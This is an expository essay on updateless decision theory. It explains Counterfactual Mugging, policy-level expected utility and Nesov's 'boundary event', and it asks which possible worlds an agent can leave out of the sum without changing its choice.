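# Which situations to count when computing expected utility in updateless decision theory

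## What does an updateless agent calculate?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose under uncertainty. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each outcome a number for how good it is (the utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the largest total. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on the internet forum LessWrong, applies this rule differently. In most theories, the agent revises its probabilities based on what it has seen and then compares the actions open to it. In Dai's theory, the agent compares complete plans for what to do in each situation it might meet, using the probabilities it had before it saw anything, and then carries out the part of the best plan that applies to its situation. Some of the later discussion, much of which took place in forum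 posts and comments, concerns which situations to include in the sum, because the agent's choice can depend on them.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) sets out the example that most of this literature uses. Omega, a reliable predictor that never lies, appears and tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails. It asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons for paying. The offer comes only once, so you gain nothing from a reputation for paying. The coin is deterministic, so there is no sizeable share of parallel worlds in which it landed heads and a version of you collects the money. You also can't bind yourself beforehand, say by contracting to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refuse, because you first hear of the game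 after the coin has landed.

A possible world is one complete way things might be, consistent with the agent's starting beliefs. The mugging needs only two, one with heads and one with tails. An event is a set of possible worlds. In a more detailed model that included the weather and the day of the week, the event "the coin lands tails" would contain many worlds. The prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it takes a given observation into account, here 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. Omega asks for money only on tails, so the only two policies to compare are paying if asked and refusing if asked.

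Nesov worked out both policies as they look before the toss. With dollars standing in for utility:

- Paying: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refusing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Now let the agent see tails and update. The probability of heads falls to 0 and that of tails rises to 1:

- Paying: 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100
- Refusing: $0

An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by the prior and then acts on it whatever it observes. It pays.

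Nesov asked his readers whether it is right to pay. One commenter considered the reverse case, in which the coin lands heads and Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, except that it simulated you on tails and you refused. The commenter argued that you would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss the two cases are equally likely, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails. Another reader replied that in Nesov's case the coin has already landed tails, so nothing you pay now can raise your chance of getting anything later. Both have the facts right, but they disagree about whether the heads world, which the agent knows is not the actual one, should keep its weight of 0.5 in the sum.

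### A formula for policies

Benya Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014) sets out the general calculation in a deliberately simple version of the theory. Every decision problem in this form has the same components, which in the mugging are as follows.

| Ingredient | In the counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|
| Possible worlds | heads; tails |
| Situations in which the agent must decide, each consisting of everything it then perceives and remembers | one: Omega reports tails and asks for $100 |
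| Actions available in each situation | pay; refuse |
| Policies, each giving one action for every situation | pay if asked; refuse if asked |
| Outcome of each policy in each world | paying: +$10,000 on heads, −$100 on tails; refusing: no change in either |
| Prior | 0.5 for each world |
| Utility | dollars gained or lost |

The value of a policy π is then the sum, over all the worlds w, of the world's prior probability times the utility of what happens there under that policy:

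V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

The agent adopts the policy with the highest V. The outcome in each world, which is used to calculate V, depends on the whole policy, including the parts that are never used in that world. If the coin lands heads, nobody asks you for anything, but whether you get the $10,000 depends on what Omega predicts your policy would have you do on tails.

The agent's own choices do not create additional worlds. There is one tails world, with one outcome for each policy, and refusing does not create another. A commenter on Fallenstein's post pointed out that this treats every coin toss as if it came before every action, which is awkward if Omega decides whether to toss a coin based on something the agent has done. The commenter suggested that a single-player game tree would model such cases better, though the mugging does not need one.

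The name "updateless" refers to the P in the formula. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) described the textbook procedure, in which the agent combines its prior with the data to get a posterior (the updated probabilities) and then maximises expected utility using the posterior. The updateless agent skips the first step and uses the prior instead. AlephNeil argued that the textbook procedure fails when a problem contains mechanical parts of the world, such as Omega, that respond to the agent's strategy for a situation whether or not that situation ever arises. He called these "telepathic robots".

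Academic work later isolated the same feature. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines updatelessness as not conditioning on observed variables. A conventional agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility given that action and its observations, whereas an updateless agent chooses the decision rule with the highest expected utility given that rule alone. This difference is enough to change behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stands before two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds $1 million only if a predictor foresaw that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent that conditions on what it sees takes both boxes. The paper points out that an updateless agent takes only the second box, even if it otherwise counts only the causal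 effects of its actions.

In the mugging, the observation rules out the heads world. Fallenstein also discusses a puzzle by the forum user Psy-Kosh in which the observation only makes one of the worlds improbable. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that lands heads one time in a thousand. On heads, it asks all of them to choose between the answers H and T, and humanity survives only if everyone says H. On tails, it asks one person at random, and humanity survives if that person says T. If everyone's policy is to say H, the chance of survival is 1/1,000. If n people have the policy of saying T, with n at least 1, humanity dies on heads and the chance of survival is 999/1,000 × n/1,000,000. This is highest, at 0.999, when all million people would say T.

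Someone who updates on being asked reasons differently. Being asked is certain on heads and has a one-in-a-million chance on tails, so they now put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads, and H looks like the safe answer. The others reason the same way, which produces the policy that saves humanity one time in a thousand. This reasoning is harder to defend than refusing to pay Omega, because everyone in the rooms wants the same thing and no one is giving up money for a stranger's benefit in a world that never happened.

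### Dai's program S

Wei Dai (2009) arrived at the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* by treating the agent as a decision algorithm, a program S. Its input X is a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output Y. The physical universe is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. Since the agent may be unsure which program the universe is, S has a list of candidates P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over the ways they might run.

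On receiving X, the algorithm estimates, for each possible output Y, how the listed programs would run if S returned Y on input X. Dai assigned this estimating to a "mathematical intuition" and left how it works as an open problem. The algorithm multiplies the utility of each combination of runs by that combination's estimated probability, adds up the results, and returns the Y with the highest total. It never uses X to rule out candidates and rescale the probabilities of the rest. It uses X only to identify where in the programs this particular choice has an effect.

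Dai wrote the counterfactual mugging as a short program of this kind, with heads and tails swapped from Nesov's version. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S gives the money. If it lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S does on "heads" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S gives. With a perfect predictor, giving leaves $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Keeping the money leaves $100 either way, so the gap is $4,950, as before. Dai required only that giving make the favourable prediction sufficiently more likely, not that the predictor be perfect. The increase in probability times 0.5 × $10,000 has to exceed 0.5 × $100, so any increase above one percentage point is enough.

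An updateless agent still responds to evidence. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent states a probability of red before each draw and receives a score that rewards accurate probabilities. S keeps its weights on the possible orders of the balls fixed and looks for the function from past draws to predictions that scores best on average over those orders. The best function gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would state the same probabilities.

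In this first version S picks one output for the one input it has received. Dai later changed it so that the agent picks a whole table of responses at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives exact formulas for both. In the revised version the agent computes, for every function f from inputs to outputs,

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E ranges over the possible combined histories of the programs and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f. The calculation makes no reference to any input, so the agent can do it once and afterwards simply look up its response to whatever it observes. The function f is a policy in the sense above. In the mugging, where only one input matters, the two versions agree.

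### Which worlds the sum runs over

A commenter on *SUDT* objected that the formula settles the mugging only for agents with the right values. An agent who cares only about outcomes in the world they find themselves in can maximise expected utility and still refuse to pay once Omega approaches. Fallenstein replied that an agent's values are part of the problem and not for a decision theory to dictate. The reply added that, in the mugging, assigning the same fixed utility to every outcome in which nobody experiences the moment of decision gives the same result as updating. Fallenstein distrusted this as a general defence of updating, since the two methods give different results when a decision determines whether the agent exists as an observer. Another commenter doubted that the theory handles the mugging correctly while the place of selfish values remains unclear, since two copies of an updateless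 agent care equally about each other and two copies of a typical selfish human would not.

The fixed utility has this effect because it adds the same amount to every policy's total, so it cancels when the agent compares policies. The world is still in the sum, but it no longer influences the choice. An agent that never updates can therefore act as if it had updated, depending on which worlds make a difference in its calculation.

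In the examples so far, the list of situations was given: two worlds for the mugging, and the possible orders of ten balls for the urn. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a forum post of July 2009, asked readers who would pay Omega where the two 0.5s in their calculation had come from. They came from a state of knowledge in which Omega had described the game but had not yet reported the toss, and a person who meets Omega in the street was never in that state. Dai's algorithm also needs a list, since the programs its preferences cover are part of its code. As a default, Dai suggested including every structure that exists in mathematics, an idea he took from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all such structures are physically real. He acknowledged that this would require solutions to his open problems in their most general form.

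The formula does not specify which possible worlds to include. The boundary event is the set of worlds over which the agent computes the expected utility of its policies, ignoring all others. Nesov introduced the term in a 2011 discussion, where he argued that nobody can apply the theory without choosing such a set. If B is the boundary event, the agent ranks policies by the restricted sum, which is the sum of P(w) × U(w, π) over the worlds in B. In the mugging, if B contains both heads and tails, the sum is $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing. If B contains only tails, the sum is −$50 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent keeps its money, even though it has not updated and its prior and utilities have not changed.

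## Why can the calculation not cover every possible situation?

An agent that could sum over every world its starting beliefs allow would need no boundary event. Nesov argued on 4 February 2011 that nobody can apply the theory this way. He was replying to FAWS, a LessWrong commenter, in a dispute over a puzzle in which you see an unreliable calculator display "even". Nesov's analysis took that display as given but kept the probabilities from before anyone looked at it. FAWS objected that holding an observation fixed without updating on it misapplies the theory. In Dai's formulation, the input X contains all of the agent's memories and observations, so an ideal updateless agent holds none of them fixed.

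Nesov conceded that this was a misapplication "strictly speaking", but said that everyone who uses the theory has to do something similar. His argument runs as follows:

1. An ideal updateless agent holds no observation fixed. Everything it perceives or remembers is an input to its policy.
2. The description of a thought experiment is also something the agent observes. You know about Omega's coin only because you read or heard about it.
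3. The agent therefore can't take the description as given either. It needs a policy for every description it might have received, and it has to compare policies across all of them.
4. So whatever thought experiment you present, the agent replies that it must first compute expected utility over all possible thought experiments, and the discussion goes no further.

Nesov concluded that anyone applying the theory in real life has to stipulate the problem, and with it "the boundary event in which all relevant possibilities are contained". He added that FAWS had also drawn a boundary, but one step earlier. FAWS let the calculator's display vary, because it is called an observation in the puzzle, but kept the rest of the story fixed. FAWS accepted that a boundary is necessary. The remaining dispute was whether to update on the things held fixed, and FAWS used an urn example to show that not updating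 on them gives wrong values.

The problem statement for the counterfactual mugging stipulates that Omega exists and tells the truth, that the coin is fair and that the prize is $10,000. Under these assumptions, the expected value of paying is $4,950. An agent that held none of them fixed would also have to consider worlds in which the prize is $50, the coin is weighted, or the predictor is Nomega, who rewards people for refusing Omega.

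The fourth step is the least complete, because Nesov didn't say what would stop an agent from summing over every possible situation. There are several obstacles, some harder to remove than others.

### Too many worlds and too many policies

To compute the whole sum, an agent needs a prior over every complete way things might be. Nobody has written down such a prior, and the list of possibilities can be very long even for a single ordinary choice. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) describes a standard way to make the list exhaustive, with one state for each way of assigning a consequence to every available action. If there are two possible consequences, two actions give four states and four actions give 16. Ten actions and ten possible consequences give ten billion states, and the agent needs a probability for each.

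Schipper uses a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg to show that leaving out states that look far-fetched can make common preferences impossible to justify. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown mix. Bet A pays $100 if a red ball is drawn, and bet B pays $100 if a green one is. Bet C pays on red or blue, and bet D pays on green or blue. Many people prefer A to B and D to C. If the only states counted are the three colours, no probabilities can justify both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than green and the second requires the opposite.

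Schipper then supposes that the person slightly doubts the experimenter's description. The urn might hold 30 balls of each colour plus one brown ball, on which A and D pay and B and C don't. The expected values of A, B, C and D are then about $34, $33, $66 and $67, so both preferences maximise expected utility. The extra state has a probability of 1 in 91, and the argument still works if it is much smaller. People who study ordinary decision theory therefore also have to choose which possibilities to include, and their verdict can depend on that choice.

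Even an agent given the complete prior would have to compare policies. After ten yes-or-no observations, it could have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 records. If it then chooses between two actions, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits. In many problems, the agent can choose the best action for each record separately, which takes only 1,024 comparisons. This method can fail when a predictor responds to the whole policy, as predictors do in the problems that updateless decision theory was designed for.

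More computing power would help with a large finite problem, but not if the agent's list contains every computer program, because no general procedure can tell which programs eventually finish. An agent with such a list could at best approximate its own prior.

### A sum that may not exist

Unlimited computing power wouldn't help if the sum had no value. The St Petersburg game, a gambling problem, shows how this can happen. The player wins 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If the game also has losses that grow in the same way, the sum contains endless terms of +1 and −1 and has no value, finite or infinite.

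De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that this happens under fairly general conditions. His agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment returns a perception, and this continues forever. An environment is a rule that determines each perception from the agent's actions so far. Together, the environment and the agent's policy fix the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. De Blanc makes these assumptions:

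- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- A program can calculate a positive lower bound on the probability of each computable environment from its description. For example, the i-th program on a list might get a weight of at least 2⁻ⁱ.
- Utility depends only on the sequence of perceptions.
- Utility has no upper limit, and a program can find, for any number, a finite run of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility.

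The proof relies on how much a short program can produce. Take the first n programs on a list and let B(n) be the largest number that any of them outputs before stopping. No program can calculate a ceiling that B(n) always stays under, so B(n) repeatedly overtakes any rate of growth that can be computed. De Blanc matches these numbers with environments that deliver at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments can't shrink faster than a computable rate, because of the second assumption. For infinitely many of them, then,

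probability × utility ≥ 1.

A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 can't converge to a finite value. Every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined if utility is unbounded above, minus infinity or undefined if it is unbounded below, and undefined if it is unbounded in both directions.

Updating doesn't solve the problem, because de Blanc's result already applies to expected utility conditional on what the agent has seen. For any history, some computable environments would have produced exactly that history and will go on to produce enormous utility. Updating never lowers the probability of these environments, because they fit the observations perfectly.

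The difference in expected utility between two policies can also be undefined. Showing this requires a small change to the construction in the proof, because the environments there deliver the enormous utility whatever the agent does, so their contributions might cancel. Suppose the policies begin with different actions. Some computable environments deliver the enormous utility only after the first policy's opening action, and others only after the second's. The difference between the policies then has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and infinitely many of at most −1, so it is undefined.

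De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this result. The agent's utility function could be uncomputable, or it could depend on something other than perceptions. He calls the assumption that utility depends on perceptions perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper, comparing it to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. Dai's agent has preferences about how programs run, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. The agent could also consider fewer environments, which amounts to choosing a boundary event. De Blanc says the simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, which makes every expected utility finite.

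*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) independently supports this remedy. It derives expected utility from postulates about consistent preferences, and a footnote in this edition reports that Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered that these postulates imply bounded utility. An agent that satisfies them avoids de Blanc's problem. Such an agent still needs a prior and has far too many policies to compare, so the practical case for limiting which situations to count rests mainly on these two obstacles.

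### Savage's small worlds

Savage described the practical difficulty in 1954, in the first edition of the book. Like an updateless agent, he treats a whole plan as a single choice. In his example, a man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette, and he offers to finish making it. He must decide what to do with a sixth egg, which may be rotten. The man's options are complete plans, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and, if it proves rotten, having toast.

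Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, he wrote, it would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in every detail and for every state of the world, and choose one immediately. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human ability, as is even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess in this way. People instead apply the approach to relatively simple problems by artificially confining their attention to a "small world". Savage couldn't formulate criteria for choosing a small world, and he believed the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience for which no complete general rules exist.

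Later in the book, Savage tried to say what makes a small world satisfactory. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan, a convertible or neither. A simple analysis treats each car as a definite prize. But the value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets a holiday somewhere warm, whether someone in his family falls ill and whether prices rise. An outcome that looks certain in the small world is therefore a gamble in the "grand world", Savage's name for the full set of states.

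Savage's small worlds and Nesov's boundary events simplify the calculation in different ways. Savage divides the grand world into groups of states and treats each group as one state, so every possibility still belongs to some group. Nesov leaves some possible worlds out. The usual version of counterfactual mugging does both. It groups together all the worlds in which Omega's coin lands heads, whatever the weather, and it omits the worlds in which Omega never appears.

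Even Savage's milder simplification can mislead. He found that a small world can satisfy all of his postulates and still yield different probabilities from the grand world. In a simplified example, suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer and a wet one are equally likely, and the convertible is worth 3 units to him if the summer is sunny and 1 if it is wet. A ticket that wins the car in a sunny summer is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and one that wins it in a wet summer is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An analyst who treats the car as a fixed prize would see that the first ticket is worth three times as much as the second and infer that Jones's probability for sun is 0.75, when it is actually 0.5.

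This can't happen if the difference in value between the prizes is the same, on average, whichever small-world event occurs. Savage thought that people often have good reason to assume this, for example when the event is a draw of numbered lottery tickets that has no other bearing on their lives. But he admitted that checking the condition seems to require taking the grand world "much too seriously", since the purpose of the small world was to avoid having to describe the grand one.

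Adding a catch-all to the list of situations doesn't make it complete in a useful way. In a discussion with other statisticians, Savage remarked that one can always complete a list of hypotheses with "something else", although the probability of a particular observation given "something else" is likely to be especially vague. An updateless agent has a further problem, because it also needs to know how well each policy would do under "something else", and the label doesn't specify what would happen.

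Savage's readers have disagreed about how much the restriction to small worlds matters. Binmore complains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that modern Bayesians apply Savage's theory everywhere, although Savage thought it ridiculous to use it outside a small world. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap, which suggests that the restriction sorts situations into two kinds. Savage himself described a small world as something a person carves out of the grand one to make a decision, and he kept the single lifelong decision as the theory's ideal.

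*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) puts more emphasis on the fact that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use in them. Shafer treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. Such an argument may or may not be persuasive, and sometimes a different kind of argument is better. Applied to Nesov's boundary event, this would mean that the expected gain of $4,950 from paying Omega is only as persuasive as the comparison between your situation and a bet on a fair coin.

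Jim Joyce raised a related objection to David Lewis's causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they would cause. As Stern (2017) reports in *Interventionist decision theory*, Joyce argued that Lewis's version is inadequate because it does not apply to the small-world decisions people actually face. Stern revised the theory so that it could use the causal models people build for particular problems. Updateless decision theory needs a similar adaptation because its formula also refers to complete worlds, which its users can describe only partially.

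This problem is a reason to prefer a rival theory only if the rival avoids it. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, makes this reply to supporters of Conviction Narrative Theory, a psychological theory that people make decisions by constructing stories about the future. He accuses them of a double standard because they fault probabilistic theories over grand-world problems but praise their own theory for how it handles small-world ones. The same reply applies when updateless decision theory is singled out for this problem, but its users still have no rule for choosing which situations to count.

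### Does the prior supply a boundary?

One might answer that an ideal agent's prior already limits the calculation to worlds with positive probability, since a world with probability zero adds nothing to the sum as long as its utility is finite. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) proposes a requirement of this kind, called austerity, under which a decision theory should exclude events that the agent deems impossible. The paper criticises Savage's framework for forcing agents to consider such events.

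An ideal agent that has bounded utility and can do the computation should sum over every situation its prior allows, so nobody would have to choose a boundary. Nesov's concession that holding observations fixed is strictly a misapplication of the theory is compatible with this, because his argument was about using the theory in real life.

The answer is much less helpful to anyone else. A prior broad enough to serve an agent before it has observed anything gives some probability to a vast number of worlds, including worlds with Omega, with Nomega and with neither. Cutting the prior down by hand creates a different problem. Suppose the agent gives zero probability to ever meeting Omega, and then meets it. Policies that differ only in how they respond to Omega all have the same expected utility under that prior, so the agent has no reason to prefer one response to another.

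A rule that excludes impossible situations must also specify when the agent judges them impossible. Once Omega has truthfully reported tails, the agent knows that the heads world is not actual. If the agent excludes everything it now considers impossible, only the tails world remains, and it refuses to pay. To include heads, it must use what it considered possible before the report.

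## When can situations be left out without changing the choice?

Leaving the heads world out of the counterfactual mugging changes the choice from paying to refusing. Other omissions do no harm. If a lottery in another country has the same result however you would answer Omega, you can ignore it. To see what separates the two cases, take any boundary event B and split the expected utility of a policy π into two parts:

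V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π) over worlds inside B + Σ P(w) × U(w, π) over worlds outside B

The part inside B is the restricted sum. Now compare π with another policy ρ by subtracting one total from the other:

V(π) − V(ρ) = (difference inside B) + (difference outside B)

An agent that uses B as its boundary event counts only the difference inside B. It still ranks the two policies correctly unless the difference outside B favours the opposite policy and is larger.

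In the mugging, if B contains only the tails world, paying is $50 worse than refusing inside B and 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 better outside it. If B contains only the heads world, paying is $5,000 better inside B and $50 worse outside it, so the agent chooses correctly even though it has left out the world it is actually in.

### Differences, not sizes

An event can be likely and important and still have no effect on the choice. Suppose you have a 1 in 100 chance of inheriting $1 million, whatever you would say to Omega. This adds $10,000 to the expected value of paying and the same amount to that of refusing, so it cancels out, even though it is about twice what is at stake in the mugging.

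Savage made a version of this idea one of his postulates and called it the sure-thing principle. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates it with a race between three horses. One bet pays $100 if horse A wins, and another pays $100 if horse B wins. The principle requires anyone who prefers the bet on A to keep that preference if both bets are changed to also pay $100 when horse C wins. The case where C wins can't help decide between the bets, because both pay the same in it. Under a closely related postulate, adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state should not change how the options rank.

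Savage called an event null if the agent regards all acts as equivalent when it occurs. Pawitan and Lee point out that a null event need not be impossible, and give the example of someone who has no preference about what happens to his wealth after he dies. An agent can therefore leave out worlds it considers quite likely, which the rule of excluding only impossible events would not permit.

For an updateless agent, two policies agree outside B only if they lead to equally good outcomes there, even if they prescribe the same actions. In the heads world, where nobody asks you for anything, paying if asked and refusing if asked prescribe the same behaviour, but their outcomes differ by $10,000. Savage's principle concerns what the agent gets in each state, so it doesn't justify leaving out the heads world.

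### When a small difference is small enough

A nonzero outside difference can still be too small to matter. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. You can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. They model the predictor as tossing a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to put $1 million in the opaque box. On tails, it simulates you and puts the $1 million there only if the simulated you takes just the opaque box.

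Splitting the expected values between the two sides of the coin gives:

| Policy | Predictor fills at random | Predictor simulates you | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $250,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Take both boxes | $250,500 | $500 | $251,000 |
| Advantage of taking one box | −$500 | $499,500 | $499,000 |

An agent that counted only the worlds with a simulation would leave out a real cost of $500 and still choose correctly. If it instead counted only the worlds where the predictor fills the box at random, it would take both boxes and lose $499,000 in expected value.

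The same comparison explains the threshold of one percentage point for Omega's accuracy in the mugging. At that point, the expected gain in the heads world is 0.01 × $5,000 = $50, which equals the cost of paying in the tails world. If Omega's prediction depends on your policy more weakly than this, you can leave out the heads world without changing the choice.

Both differences have to use the same prior. If you gave the game a probability of one in a million before you heard of it, the inside difference is $4,950 divided by a million, or about half a cent. An outside difference of one cent in the opposite direction would reverse the choice. It would be a mistake to dismiss that cent by comparing it with the $4,950 in the problem statement, because $4,950 is the difference given that the game is taking place.

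When counting only the worlds in B changes the choice, the loss is limited by how much the total outside B varies between policies. If that total varies by at most d, the policy with the highest total inside B is at most d worse than the best policy overall, because the best policy can't do better inside B and can gain at most d outside it. If the excluded worlds where the choice of policy matters have a combined probability of p, and the choice changes utility by at most M in each of them, then d is at most p × M. This bound is useful only if M is finite.

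### Recognising a harmless omission

Calculating the outside difference exactly would mean computing the sum that the boundary event is supposed to avoid, but one can sometimes show that the difference is zero without calculating it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai says that his algorithm S, on receiving the input X, can safely ignore a program if the program never runs S on X and its behavior is logically independent of the output S gives on X. Such a program runs in the same way whatever S returns, so it adds the same amount to the value of every option.

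Both requirements are necessary. Omega might predict the choice by reading the agent's program without running it. Nothing in the heads world would then run the program on the request for $100. But whether Omega pays still depends on what the program would return, so the agent can't ignore that world. Dai's requirement of logical independence can be hard to verify, since the agent may be unsure what follows from its own output.

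Dai's most ambitious version of the agent has preferences about every structure in mathematics. He says it would optimise the parts that depend logically on its decisions, provided it can reason or form intuitions about them. The argument above shows that leaving out parts that don't depend on the agent's decisions is harmless. It doesn't justify leaving out parts the agent can't reason about, because the agent's decisions might make a large difference there without it being able to tell.

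Most everyday problems meet Dai's requirements easily. Suppose you decide whether to take an umbrella after hearing a weather forecast. No predictor is involved, so what you would do after a dry forecast has no effect on days when the forecast is wet. You can work out the best action for each forecast separately, using only the worlds in which you hear that forecast, and then combine the answers into a policy. FAWS, the commenter who argued with Nesov about the unreliable calculator, conceded that updating should give the right answer wherever causal and updateless decision theory agree, and said that they agree on "most boring problems".

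In less ordinary problems, an agent may have to leave out situations without being able to prove that this won't change its choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) discusses this for Savage's small worlds, asking whether making more considerations explicit can change which act is best. According to the paper, Savage retreated to an ideal in which every unstated consideration is already implicit, so stating it never changes the decision. The paper instead accepts that the decision can change, and recommends starting with a small world and enlarging it over time.

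The paper acknowledges that, as a result, an agent might commit to one act when further thought would have led it to choose another, and that the two acts together might guarantee a loss. The paper treats this as harmless because nobody would carry out the second act after committing to the first. An updateless agent could likewise treat its boundary event as provisional and add situations as it finds reasons to think they matter, but this helps only if it finds those reasons before it has to act.

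### What updating adds

Updating on B leaves out the worlds outside B, as the restricted sum does, and then divides what remains by the probability of B:

expected utility of π given B = (restricted sum for π) / P(B)

If B is the tails world in the mugging, dividing by its probability of 1/2 turns the −$50 for paying into −$100 and leaves the $0 for refusing unchanged. Dividing every policy's total by the same positive number can't change how the policies rank. Updating therefore leads to refusal only because it drops the heads world.

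This argument assumes that B has the same probability under every policy. In Fallenstein's version of the theory, this is true if B is a fixed set of worlds, because the worlds have their probabilities before the agent chooses. The assumption can fail if B stands for "the agent makes a certain observation" and the agent's policy affects how likely that observation is, as in the puzzle with two transparent boxes. McAllister's formula also allows the assumption to fail, since the probability M(f, E) of a history can depend on the policy f.

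Suppose policy π has a restricted sum of 4 and gives B a probability of 0.5, while policy ρ has a restricted sum of 3 and gives B a probability of 0.3. The restricted sum favours π. Updating divides each sum by the probability of B, which gives 8 for π and 10 for ρ, so it favours ρ.

The restricted sum isn't reliable here either. Subtract 10 from the utility of every outcome, which changes nothing about what the agent prefers. The total over all worlds falls by 10 for each policy, so the correct ranking stays the same. But the restricted sum for π falls by 0.5 × 10 to −1, and the one for ρ falls by 0.3 × 10 to 0, so it now favours ρ as well. When the policy affects the probability of B, the agent can't tell which policy is better without considering how good things are when B doesn't happen. It can still use the updated values if it also keeps track of the two things that updating discards:

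V(π) = P(B under π) × (expected utility of π given B) + (sum outside B under π)

### FAWS's urn

The problem statement normally describes some things as already known. FAWS illustrates the error of holding such facts fixed without updating on them with an urn game. The urn contains either 90% red and 10% blue balls or the reverse, with equal prior probability. You have drawn a red ball and put it back. You draw again, and gain 1 unit of utility if the second ball has the same colour as the first and lose 2 if it doesn't.

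Someone who updates on the red ball assigns the mostly red urn a probability of 0.9. The probability that the second ball is red is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the draw is worth 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.46. FAWS compared this with a calculation that sets the payoffs as if the first ball is red (red pays 1 and blue costs 2) but keeps the original even odds between the urns. The second ball is then equally likely to be red or blue, and the draw appears to be worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. If you could decline the draw and receive nothing, you would accept it under the first calculation and decline it under the second.

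Listing all four combinations of balls makes the source of the error easier to see. For example, the prior probability of two red balls is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

| First ball | Second ball | Prior probability | Real payoff | Payoff in the faulty calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Red | Blue | 0.09 | −2 | −2 |
| Blue | Red | 0.09 | −2 | 1 |
| Blue | Blue | 0.41 | 1 | −2 |

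The faulty calculation uses the probabilities of all four rows, but it applies the payoffs from inside the boundary event "the first ball is red" even to worlds in which the first ball was blue. For example, two blue balls have a probability of 0.41 and an actual payoff of 1, but the calculation counts them as a loss of 2.

There are two ways to compute the expected utility without updating the probabilities on the first ball's colour, and both favour drawing over declining. The full updateless sum uses all four rows with their real payoffs, which gives 0.82 − 0.36 = 0.46 for the policy of drawing again whatever the first colour was. The restricted sum uses only the two rows in which the first ball was red, which gives 0.41 × 1 − 0.09 × 2 = 0.23. This equals 0.46 multiplied by 0.5, the probability that the first ball is red.

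The full sum equals the updated value only because the example is symmetrical. Drawing again after a red ball and drawing again after a blue one each contribute half of the 0.46. With less symmetrical urns, the two values would generally differ, but the best action after a red ball would still be the same.

Nesov replied that fixed terms in an expected-utility calculation don't affect which policy is best. By leaving them out, the agent only loses the ability to consider how its policies influence them. He thought the mistake to avoid was "controlling something and updating it away". He had said earlier that an agent that doesn't forget any events already takes their relative probabilities into account. FAWS answered that the point about fixed terms was true but irrelevant, because Nesov was using "fixed" in a different sense. Nesov meant a term that adds the same amount to every policy's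 total, whereas FAWS meant a fact the agent treats as known, such as that a red ball now pays 1.

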